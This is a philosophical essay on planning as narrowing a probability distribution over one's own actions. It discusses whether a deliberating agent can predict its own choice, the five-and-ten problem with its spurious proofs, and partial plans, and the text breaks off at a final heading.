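# Planning as narrowing a probability distribution over one's own actions

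## What does it mean to give one's own action a probability?

An agent plans by working out what to do before doing it. Decision theorists usually describe the result as a single action, the best one available. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers start instead from an action distribution, which is a probability distribution over the actions or outputs the agent may produce. When the agent begins planning, its probability is spread over many actions. As it plans, the probability concentrates on fewer of them, and the agent may stop planning while several are still possible.

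Suppose a woman is halfway through deciding how to answer a job offer. She knows that her letter will be short and polite, but she hasn't decided whether to accept and has hardly thought about the wording. She or an observer could list the letters she might send and assign each a probability, so that the acceptances add up to 70% and the refusals to 30%. Those numbers might be her opinion about what she will do, the odds of a lottery by which she will pick the letter, or a record of how her deliberation stands so far. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

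### Three readings of the same numbers

On the credence reading, 70% is how strongly the woman believes that she will accept, just as she might believe to some degree that her sister will. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates this kind of belief from a decision by the reasons that bear on each. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose a match considers evidence, such as her opponent's strength, while a player who asks whether to lose it considers reasons for losing, such as wanting to save her energy. They may both come to believe that they will lose, but only the second has made a decision. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, gives an example of someone who seems to confuse the two. A friend comes into some money, agrees that there are better uses for it than gambling, and announces that he will still gamble it away. He insists that he is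 only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be excellent, but White is troubled that he speculates about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

On the policy reading, the numbers are a rule for acting. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent draws its action at random with those probabilities. Designers of learning systems sometimes build in this randomness deliberately, as in the epsilon-exploration that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss in *Embedded Agency*. There, an agent takes every action with at least some small probability so that it can learn the effects of actions it would otherwise never try. Policies can also describe people, who often decide differently when they meet the same problem several times. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) model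 this by letting the agent choose a distribution over decisions instead of the single decision of classical theory. They caution that such a model can be mechanistic, meant to represent what the agent does while it reasons, or an "as if" model that merely fits the behaviour. A 70/30 policy may therefore describe a person correctly even if she does not choose at random.

On the search reading, the numbers are the weights that a planner currently attaches to the candidates it has not ruled out, and it discards them once it has chosen. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, describes about the simplest process of this kind, in which a program starts from an initial state, collects the states it knows how to reach, and stops when it finds the goal among them. This program only labels states as "reachable" or "ruled out". A slightly richer one could attach numbers, such as the share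 of the remaining thinking time each candidate will get, and these need not match how often anything happens.

The difference shows up in behaviour. Suppose the woman faced the same offer a hundred times, in the same frame of mind and with no memory of the other occasions. If 70/30 is her policy, she accepts about 70 times, and more thought would not change that. If 70/30 is the state of her search, and she habitually sends whichever letter leads when time runs out, then she accepts all hundred times if stopped now. The 30% affected only how long she dwelt on the case for declining. If 70/30 is her credence, it does not determine how often she accepts. Her deliberation may go the same way every time, so that she always sends the same letter but does not yet know which. A credence is judged by its calibration, meaning that across all the varied occasions on which she gives 70% to doing something,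 she should do it about 70% of the time.

It also affects how well she does. Suppose accepting is worth 10 to her and declining is worth 6. She gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 on average with the random policy, and 10 with the search that outputs its leading option. The credence alone doesn't change what she gets, unless believing that she will accept makes her more likely to accept.

The readings can coincide. If a woman knows she is about to choose between two actions by rolling a die weighted 70/30, her policy and her credence have the same numbers. But we cannot infer a policy from a credence, and much of what follows depends on not doing so.

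### Why a deterministic agent can be unsure of its own output

An obvious objection to the credence reading is that if the woman's brain, or a computer program in her place, is deterministic, then the letter that comes out is already determined, so there seems to be nothing left to be uncertain about.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that the observer knows. She may still be unsure of the output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss she hasn't seen, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* calls the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical. She can settle the digit by thinking alone, but no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell.

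A deliberating agent's output is the result of a computation it has not finished. According to Yudkowsky, a decision procedure must suppose that it outputs A and work out what follows, do the same for B, and compare the results. All but one of these suppositions will turn out false, and on his account the procedure cannot know which one is true until it has finished running. That seems right about what the search itself has established. It is less clearly right about everything the agent might know, because information can also come from elsewhere. For example, a friend who knows a woman well might correctly tell her what she will choose while she is still deliberating.

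Ordinary probability theory does not allow this sort of ignorance. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second be at least as probable as the first. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every true statement about the digits of π, because those statements are mathematical truths, so a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of each digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that knows its own source code and obeys the standard rules should already know its own action. The woman halfway through her letter is not such an agent, and neither is any program that needs time to compute.

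So the credence reading needs some account of reasonable probabilities for unfinished computations. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if a statement is true and 0 otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are acceptable if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against them while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a computable procedure can meet this standard. For example, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, provided there is no quick way of predicting the digits. The result shows that probabilities about one's own unfinished reasoning can be principled. It does not supply a way of deciding, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, and the procedure is far too slow to use.

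### Measuring what is still open

Three quantities recur in everything that follows. The entropy of a distribution measures its uncertainty in bits:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Suppose the woman is choosing among four letters (accept warmly, accept formally, decline warmly, decline formally) and each has probability 1/4. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she rules out declining and the two remaining letters are equally likely, the entropy falls to 1 bit. When only one letter remains, the entropy is zero. Unequal odds leave less uncertainty than equal ones, so a 70/30 split between accepting and declining has an entropy of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 split. "Narrowing" will mean lowering the entropy of an action distribution by planning.

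Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once some other fact is known:

H(A | B) = Σ p(b) H(A | B = b)

With four equally likely letters, learning whether she accepts leaves two possible letters in either case. The conditional entropy of the letter given the verdict is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution p has moved from another, q:

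D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a) / q(a))

A move from 50/50 to 70/30 gives 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits. The measure is zero when the two distributions are equal, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Comparing it with entropy also distinguishes narrowing from a change of mind. If the woman goes from 70/30 in favour of accepting to 30/70, her distribution moves by 0.49 bits, but its entropy stays at 0.88 bits.

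Conditional entropy helps separate uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's own output. Suppose the firm that made the offer is equally likely to be sound or close to bankruptcy, and the woman will find out which before she replies. She has already resolved to accept if it is sound and to decline if it is not. Her uncertainty about her letter's verdict is then 1 bit, but given the state of the firm it is zero, and she has nothing left to work out. Now suppose instead that she knows the firm is sound, knows the salary and the hours too, and is still at 50/50. The whole bit then concerns her own output. The calculation gives the same result whether she is still deliberating or has resolved to toss a coin, although more thinking can remove the uncertainty only if she is still deliberating.

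### Choosing the best, or narrowing

In the standard picture of choice, the agent assigns no probability to its own action. It scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score, written arg max f(a), where f(a) is the score of action a, usually its expected utility. The score accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, and he may press a button just to find out, but he never has to think about himself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works the same way. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. The action she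 will take is a fact about that world, so she can be uncertain about it too.

The standard picture also assumes that the agent can score every option. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word letters, counting the nonsensical ones, and nobody compares them one by one. A defender can fairly reply that arg max is only meant to define the right answer, and that how an agent finds it is an engineering question. So the probabilistic view has to offer more than the observation that searching takes time. One can state this view as three claims.

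1. Distributions can represent an agent's actions while it is still choosing. This is cheap if it means only that one can write the numbers down. As Gottwald and Braun note, one can rescale any list of non-negative scores (not all zero) so that it adds up to 1. The claim has content only if the numbers do some work as probabilities, whether by forecasting the action, generating it or steering the search for it.

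2. Planning narrows these distributions. Gottwald and Braun picture deliberation in this way, as a search that progressively rules out options and turns a starting distribution into a less uncertain one. Yudkowsky gives a neat instance. A solver has to cover any one of three boards with dominoes, and each board has a square missing. Colour the squares alternately, and every domino must cover one square of each colour; only one of the boards has equal numbers of the two. If the solver began with equal weights on the boards, that single observation takes the entropy about which board to use from 1.58 bits to zero, and it leaves open where the dominoes go.

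3. Narrowing can stop short of commitment, the point at which an agent settles on one action and no longer treats the alternatives as open. On the policy reading this is easy to picture, since the agent can act from a distribution that still has 0.88 bits in it. On the search reading, some further rule has to pick the output. On the credence reading, the woman may stay unsure until the moment she signs, but a letter that accepts is still not a 70% acceptance.

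The second claim needs a qualification, because planning does not narrow the distribution at every step. Suppose the woman gives 90% to accepting (0.47 bits of uncertainty) and then sits down to work out the commute. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the result will make her certain to accept and a 20% chance that it will leave her at 50/50, which is consistent with her 90% because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. On average the calculation will leave her with 0.2 bits, but one time in five it will raise her uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1. If her probabilities are coherent, her expected uncertainty cannot increase, by the theorem that conditional entropy is never greater than entropy. The theorem does not apply when she adds a new option. If she is split evenly between accepting and declining, then thinks of asking for a later start and finds all three equally likely, her uncertainty rises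 from 1 bit to 1.58.

Theories that turn such distributions into action use different readings. Control as inference is a family of methods that condition on an artificial event, which is more probable when reward is high. It relies on the policy reading, because the resulting distribution is a rule from which the agent draws its actions. Active inference relies on the credence reading. The agent has beliefs about which course of action it will follow, weights them by a score called expected free energy, and acts to make them true. Theories of self-fulfilling belief also rely on the credence reading, but on these theories the credence helps bring the action about. The agent therefore has to look for a fixed point, a credence that stays correct once the world has reacted to it.

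## Can an agent predict its action while still deciding?

On the credence reading, the woman with the job offer may be 70% confident, halfway through deliberating, that she will accept. Some philosophers deny that she can reasonably assign any probability to accepting while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among, and Isaac Levi later gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both object only to her credences about the options she is weighing, not to an observer's forecast of what she will do or to her own forecast of a choice she has not begun to consider.

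Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. On the strong form, she should assign no probability to any of them. She may be certain that she will either accept or decline an offer, but a 70/30 credence between the two would violate the strong form, though not the weak one. Levi thinks such a credence is useless because it serves none of the purposes for which an agent needs probabilities, but he does not think that holding it is contradictory.

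### Do credences about one's own options have a use?

Spohn's first argument starts from the formula for expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) u(A, s)

Here P(s | A) is the probability of a state of the world s given that the agent does A, and u(A, s) is how good the result would be. Suppose that if the woman accepts, the firm has an 80% chance of surviving, which would be worth 12 to her, and a 20% chance of failing, which would be worth 2. Accepting is then worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10, whether she thinks she is 1% or 99% likely to accept. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), quotes Spohn's conclusion that an agent's choices and preferences could never reveal the probability she assigns to her own action, so a model that explains those choices should leave it out.

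White adds that an agent who did use the probability of her own action as a reason would undermine that reason. For example, someone lying in bed thinks she will probably stay there, takes this as a reason to get up, and decides to get up. She then no longer thinks she will probably stay, so she no longer has that reason to get up.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, grants that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying them. He says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", in a passage that the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes. But he sees no need to ban the beliefs to prevent the fallacy, since they cancel out of the formula, and he thinks no plausible account of agency and freedom can do without them. Hájek borrows a parallel from Edward Elliott. A farmer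 choosing what to plant cannot affect the weather, so how much she likes rain for its own sake makes no difference to her choice, but there is still a fact about whether she likes it.

I think this parallel shows that a credence can exist without helping anyone choose. It is less effective against Levi, who objected only that the credence was useless. Hájek replies that the primary purpose of a credence is to record uncertainty, and that our uncertainty about our own acts is connected to our uncertainty about much else. He imagines deliberating between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a credence about going to Iraq, he may not have one about his wife's worrying either.

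The ban can also rule out credences about events much more loosely connected to the act than that. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled two boxes based on its forecast of whether the agent will take one or both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever she chooses. If she thinks it 42% likely that the predictor forecast one box, she is committed to a 40% credence that she will take one box, because 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Levi accepts this and concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. He also rejects causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, because he thinks it needs these forbidden probabilities wherever it disagrees with its rivals. Joyce denies that it needs them, while Hájek, who agrees with Joyce on the main question, thinks it sometimes does.

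Hájek supposes he is now 50% confident that he will order red wine tonight. On the strong thesis, this credence disappears when he picks up the wine list and returns, at 0 or 1, when he has chosen. But Bayesians hold that credences should change in response to evidence, and picking up a wine list is not evidence that could leave him with no credence at all. Deliberation also doesn't usually feel like a period without expectations. If a dean adds $10,000 to a job offer that a candidate is still considering, it is natural for the candidate to think she is now more likely to accept.

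### What a bet on one's own act can reveal

Spohn's second argument concerns measurement. In a tradition going back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, an agent's credence in an event is her betting rate, the price she considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. Suppose act A is worth 5 to an agent and act B is worth 4, and she is offered a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 3 if she does B. If a sealed die chose for her, with a 30% chance of B, the bet would be fair, because 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. So we might expect an agent who is glad to buy the bet to think B more than 30% likely.

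But this agent controls which act she does, so offering her the bet can change the act whose probability it was meant to measure. If she buys the bet, B is worth 4 + 3 − 0.9 = 6.1 and A is worth 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. Without the bet, her best option is A, worth 5. She therefore buys the bet and does B, even if a minute earlier she was nearly sure that she would do A.

A bet on B with prize S and price P is worth buying if 4 + S − P is more than 5, so the decision depends only on whether the net gain, S − P, is more than 1. The agent will pay 9 for a bet that pays 11, which would normally indicate a credence of at least 82%. She will refuse to pay 0.1 for a bet that pays 1, which would normally indicate a credence of at most 10%. No single credence in B fits both decisions.

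Levi shows that even when the stakes are small, an agent's betting rates on her own actions go to 0 or 1. Suppose she prefers A to B. She can make a sure profit on any bet on A that costs less than its prize by buying the bet and doing A, so her fair price is the whole prize and her betting rate is 1. If the prize for doing B is never more than 1, she will pay nothing for a bet on B, so her rate for B is 0. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will do A, and by the weak thesis B is no longer one of her options. The same happens in every choice, so only the best options remain options, and the rule "choose the best" never rules anything out. Levi considers this fatal to any serious theory of rational choice, and he avoids it by giving up credences about the actions the agent is choosing between.

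Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, concludes that an agent can predict her action while still deliberating. One of his objections to the opposing thesis, which Levi quotes, is that an agent with any doubt about whether she will do A should hesitate to pay nearly the full prize for a bet that she will. If she is 95% sure of doing A, a bet that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if she does it loses her 0.04 on average. Levi answers that an agent with such doubts has a different set of options. In his example, the agent can choose to buy the bet and do A together, and if she doubts that she can do both, that combination is not one of her options. This is a fair defence of his example, but it limits the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction to agents with complete control over what they do next.

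Hájek instead denies that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Nobody would infer from this that he had no credence about sleeping before the offer. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of this dispute is about words. If a credence must by definition show up in bets, then deliberation does crowd out credences about one's own actions, but they argue that one can trivially extend the definition so that it doesn't.

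So the betting argument shows that bets cannot reveal an agent's credence about her own act if she controls the act and already knows that A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. But they can reveal it before she knows this. Suppose she knows that one act is worth 5 and the other 4, has not yet worked out which is which, and thinks it 70% likely that A is better. She is offered a bet that pays 0.01 if she does A. She could guarantee the prize by settling on A now, but she would then have a 30% chance of losing 1 by doing the worse act, an expected loss of 0.3. She does better to finish thinking and do whichever act is better. She then expects to win the bet with 70% probability, so she should pay up to 0.007 for it, and her betting rate is 0.7. The stakes have to be small compared with the difference in value between the acts, as they do for most ways of measuring credences by bets.

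Hájek replies to Levi that an agent may be certain she will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, and that she deliberates to find out. If Levi has in mind an ideal agent who sees the answer immediately, that agent doesn't deliberate, and Hájek remarks that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". He also doubts that certainty removes an option, since someone who is sure he will drink the red wine can still drink the white.

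### When the agent is certain

This last claim is harder to defend if the agent evaluates her options by conditional probability. The usual definition is a ratio:

P(outcome | A) = P(outcome and A) / P(A)

If the woman assigns a probability of 0.01 to declining and 0.009 to declining and being happy, her probability of being happy if she declines is 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. If she becomes certain that she won't decline, both numbers fall to zero and the ratio becomes 0/0, which is undefined. She then can't work out what declining would be worth, so she can no longer confirm that accepting is better.

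Levi and Hájek offer ways around the formula. Levi distinguishes an event of probability zero from one that the agent's beliefs rule out. For example, in an endless series of fair coin tosses, it is possible for the proportion of heads not to converge to one half, although the probability of this is zero. Hájek prefers to take conditional probabilities as basic, so that P(outcome | A) can have a value even when P(A) is zero. But this doesn't settle how the agent should get that value. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly an agent can go wrong in supplying it.

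The agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. It is a computer program with access to its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes $5, even though taking $10 would yield $10.

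In the argument below, let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first clause is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
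4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes $5.

The agent's reasoning is valid and everything it has proved is true, including "if I take $10, I get $0", which is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thought won't correct it, and experience won't either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

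Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the program's lopsided design, in which a proof can only ever lead it to take $5, contributes to the trap. An agent that acted on the first informative proof it found, starting with the shortest, would take the $10 here. But if the universe behaved the same way but was harder to predict, the genuine proof would get longer while the spurious one stayed short, and the agent could fall into the trap again.

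Their concern is that nobody can yet describe in general how an agent should reason about an action it knows it won't take. They do not expect intelligent machines to choose $5 over $10. People seem to manage this kind of reasoning. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it so odd to imagine taking the $5 that she concludes she would have to be blind to do it. This conclusion does no harm, because the $10 was the right choice. The program's absurd beliefs are about taking the $10, so they can lead it to reject the better option.

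### Keeping the choice open by force

If no real agent is ever quite certain of its action, because its hardware might fail, then the ratio is defined but may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. To put numbers on their case, suppose that left is worth 5, that right is worth 10 to a working agent, and that one time in a million the agent is damaged, goes right and ends up with −100. Because the agent goes right only when it is damaged, it calculates the expected value of going right as −100 and keeps going left, even though right would be worth more to it in working order.

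The agent would learn more if it sometimes went right while working properly. Epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random, would ensure this. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing it with a rule that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about the rest. In the five-and-ten problem, the direct cost of exploring is small, because an agent that takes the $5 one time in a hundred still averages $9.95. But in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's online post *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. An agent with a 0.1% chance of shutting itself off at each choice has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 choices.

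Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A random theft that nobody could foresee might go unpunished, and she might conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if she became someone who steals on purpose, the interviewer would see this and refuse to hire her.

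The other remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will do one thing immediately does another. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, making the conclusion false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof, so the agent cannot use "I won't take the $10" to show that the $10 is worthless. According to Garrabrant, this agent will eventually prove the correct value of each bill.

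The first drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent can't predict even its most obvious choices. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a man, Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a forecasting machine tells him he will do. The machine is 99% accurate when Bob doesn't see its forecasts, but any forecast it shows him will be wrong. An agent with the chicken rule responds to its own proofs about what it will do as Bob responds to the forecasts.

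The second problem is that an agent that mustn't know what it will do also mustn't know anything that reveals it, and it's hard to catch every case. Garrabrant notes that an agent whose search for proofs is incomplete might miss "I take $5" but prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which would be enough to complete the loop. He raises a similar difficulty for a proposal that the agent should ignore proofs about itself. Suppose it has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can ignore the proof that it takes $5 and still prove that its twin does, which makes the $10 look worthless again. Hájek's objection about his worried wife has the same structure.

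### One's own conduct as evidence or as a decision

People do not usually need random slips or deliberate contrariness to keep their choices open, but philosophers disagree about what a person should do with good evidence about her own behaviour. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, consider someone thinking of running a marathon. She has an 80% chance of getting a starting place in a lottery and, if she gets one and nothing external prevents her, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both and multiply them to get 64%.

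Marušić and Schwenkler argue that the runner must treat the two uncertainties differently. She can make her decision conditional on getting a place, but not on whether she runs. If she took the second 80% as a forecast, her view would be "I will run, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent. They think she should still use the evidence to judge how hard the project is, and so to decide whether the race is worth the effort and whether to join a training group. On their account, she can conclude that she will do something that is up to her without evidence that she will do it, because her reasoning is supposed to make the conclusion true. They concede that the 20% chance of not running can still prevent her from knowing that she will run.

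I am not sure that the combined view is incoherent. It is incoherent if "I will run" expresses full belief. But if it expresses an intention, a runner could coherently intend to finish while being 80% confident that she will. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that intentions and beliefs must fit together even if an intention is not itself a belief. The disagreement is about how close that fit has to be.

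White gives an example of why this matters. A woman would like to call her mother on Mother's Day, but she usually says something cruel when they speak. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −10, and not calling 6. If she treats her conduct on the phone as hers to decide, she calls. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will be cruel, calling is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, which is less than the 6 for not calling. She should call only if she is at least 80% sure of being kind. White thinks that responsible people have to take account of their faults in this way. He also observes that doing so is consistent with Spohn and Levi's argument, because she is now deciding whether to call, not what to say on the phone.

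White limits when a forecast of one's own behavior can justify an action, so that people can't profit from their own vices. In his example, which Hieronymi discusses, Pierre expects that he will eventually betray a friend's secret, so he tells it now to impress the popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is treating his disloyalty as an opportunity. If Pierre told the secret now because he would otherwise let it slip when it could do far more harm, White would allow that the forecast might justify him. Hieronymi accepts the contrast but thinks the fault lies in Pierre's reasons. In her view, his plan for coping with a weakness should rest on the reasons he would want to act on if he could rely on himself, and a wish to impress people isn't one of them.

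Hieronymi goes further than White in defending self-prediction, since she holds that a person can be certain of what she will decide and still have the decision to make. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a friend who knows her well is sure that she will. She trusts the friend and becomes sure of it too. She has not yet decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons that will persuade her. As she comes to see them, her confidence in the friend grows. Hieronymi explains this by separating certainty from imperviousness to our efforts, and on her view only imperviousness makes deliberation pointless. A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal may be uncertain and yet impervious to anything the patient decides. The adoption is certain, but it still depends on the woman's decision. Unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, the woman can also judge what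 the alternative would be like without relying on how likely she is to take it.

### What the objections leave standing

These arguments don't undermine the policy reading. If the woman lets a sealed die decide, with a 70% chance of accepting, she chooses to use the die but doesn't choose the result, so she can bet on it at the normal odds. Even Levi can allow her a credence about the result, because it is no longer an option under her control. If she can overrule the die, 70/30 is not really her policy, because a large enough bet will tempt her to overrule it.

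The search reading also avoids the betting argument. A planner's weights determine how much attention each candidate gets, so they are useful even though they do not appear in the expected utility formula. But such a planner faces a risk like the one in the five-and-ten problem. If it drops a candidate because of a mistakenly low estimate, it may never do the work that would have exposed the mistake.

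Spohn and Levi attack the credence reading. Their arguments allow credences about later choices, such as what the woman will say once she has called her mother. I think the replies to them show that she can also have credences about a present choice while she is still working out which option is better. But she must not count such a credence as a reason for or against an option, or let it fall to zero unless she can value the option without dividing by its probability.

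## How can a plan narrow the options without choosing one?

Suppose the woman takes the job, which is in another city and starts in March. She has decided to move, but she has not decided which street to live on or whether to bring the sofa. Her plan is partial, meaning that it settles some features of what she will do and leaves others open. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) developed a theory of intention in which each intention is an element of a partial plan.

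In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman restates what partial plans do. They settle practical questions, so the woman stops asking whether to move. They raise questions about how to carry them out, such as how to find a flat from 300 miles away, and rule out some of the answers. They also guide what she does when the time comes. If her landlord offers her a cheap two-year lease on her present flat, she can turn it down without weighing its merits, because it does not fit with moving. A review of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, adds that plans usually start out sketchy, that a person must be able to carry out all her plans together, and that she needs a special reason to drop one.

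The filter narrows her options with little deliberation. On the search reading, if she had 64 equally weighted ways to spend the spring and the move excludes 56 of them, her uncertainty falls from 6 bits to 3 before she scores any of them. But the filter may exclude something better than the plan itself. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. The design includes a safeguard against this risk: the agent discards options that conflict with its plans by default, but a second mechanism lets some of them through to be considered. The cheap lease should not make the woman reconsider the move, but an offer from her present employer to double her salary probably should.

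### A planner that commits late

Computer scientists arrived at a similar idea for practical reasons. A classical planning program searches for a series of steps that will reach a goal. If it fixes the whole order early, it may have to undo much of its work when two steps conflict. A least-commitment planner therefore adds a step only when the goal or another step requires it, and orders two steps only when the wrong order would make the plan fail.

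*A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013) extended this kind of planner to cases where the program is unsure about the world. In its example, a robot must paint a widget, process it by shipping it if it is sound or rejecting it if it is flawed, and notify its supervisor. The widget has a 30% chance of being flawed. The robot cannot see flaws, but every flawed widget starts with a blemish and no sound one does. The robot's sensor detects 90% of blemishes and never reports one that isn't there.

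One can build up the plan as follows, counting "ship or reject" as one step.

1. The goal calls for painting, processing and notifying. The planner can't tell whether to ship or reject, so it adds an inspection. Four steps can go in 24 orders.
2. Painting has no effect on a widget that the robot has already processed, so painting must come before processing. This leaves 12 orders.
3. Paint covers the blemish but doesn't repair the flaw, so an inspection after painting would reveal nothing about the flaw. Inspection must come before painting, which leaves 4 orders.
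4. The robot should notify its supervisor only when it has finished. One order is left: inspect, paint, process, notify.
5. The planner puts both shipping and rejecting into the plan and labels each with a sensor report. The robot ships if the report was "ok" and rejects if it was "bad".

The robot now has a finished plan that leaves open whether it will ship the widget. The report will be "bad" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. So on the credence reading, an observer who knows the plan has 0.84 bits of uncertainty about this choice. The uncertainty falls to zero when the observer sees the report.

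If painting always works, the plan fails only when the widget is flawed and the sensor misses the blemish, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Draper and colleagues therefore give it a 97% chance of success. A planner that can't make one step depend on the result of another can reach at most 70%, by always shipping. A single coat of paint works 95% of the time, which would lower these figures to about 92% and 67%, but the robot can paint again. It can also inspect the widget a second time, which cuts the chance that a flaw exists and goes undetected from 3% to 0.3% if the sensor's errors are independent, as Draper and colleagues assume.

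In this example, the goal fixes the order completely. If the robot also had to switch on a light, and the light affected nothing else, that step could go in any of five places. A least-commitment planner would leave all five open, so the robot could switch on the light whenever it was convenient.

### Measuring a partial plan feature by feature

To measure how much a partial plan leaves open, we can describe an output by its features and use the chain rule for entropy:

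H(F₁, F₂, F₃) = H(F₁) + H(F₂ | F₁) + H(F₃ | F₁, F₂)

The total uncertainty is the uncertainty about one feature, plus what remains about the next once the first is known, and so on.

Suppose a blogger is planning a post and is equally likely to write it for readers like Alice or readers like Bob. She will include a certain idea, X, with probability 0.9 if she writes for Alice and 0.1 if she writes for Bob. She is also equally likely to open with a joke or a story, independently of her other choices. Then she decides to write for Alice.

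| Feature | Bits before, given the features above | Bits after choosing Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1 | 0 |
| Idea X | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Opening | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2.47 | 1.47 |

Before she chose an audience, the overall probability of X was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so her uncertainty about X, taken by itself, was 1 bit. Now it is 0.47 bits, although she has not decided anything about X.

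When she settled the audience, her uncertainty about it fell by 1 bit and her uncertainty about X fell by 0.53 bits, but the total fell by only 1 bit because the two uncertainties overlapped. Adding the uncertainty of the three features separately gives 3 bits, but this counts the 0.53 bits shared by the audience and X twice. The opening has no such overlap, so if she had settled it first, she would have learned nothing about the rest of the post.

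On the credence reading, the blogger can now predict more confidently whether she will include X. On the policy reading, her rule for X hasn't changed, since she would always have included it nine times in ten for Alice. On the search reading, she now gives most of her attention to drafts with X. None of these commits her to including X. She can reasonably choose a title that suits X, because she will probably include it, and still ask next week whether Alice needs X.

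Working by features makes very large sets of options manageable. Twenty yes-or-no features describe 1,048,576 different posts, but a writer who settles them one at a time makes only 20 choices. However, she has to judge the early choices before she has made the later ones.

### Does planning require predicting oneself?

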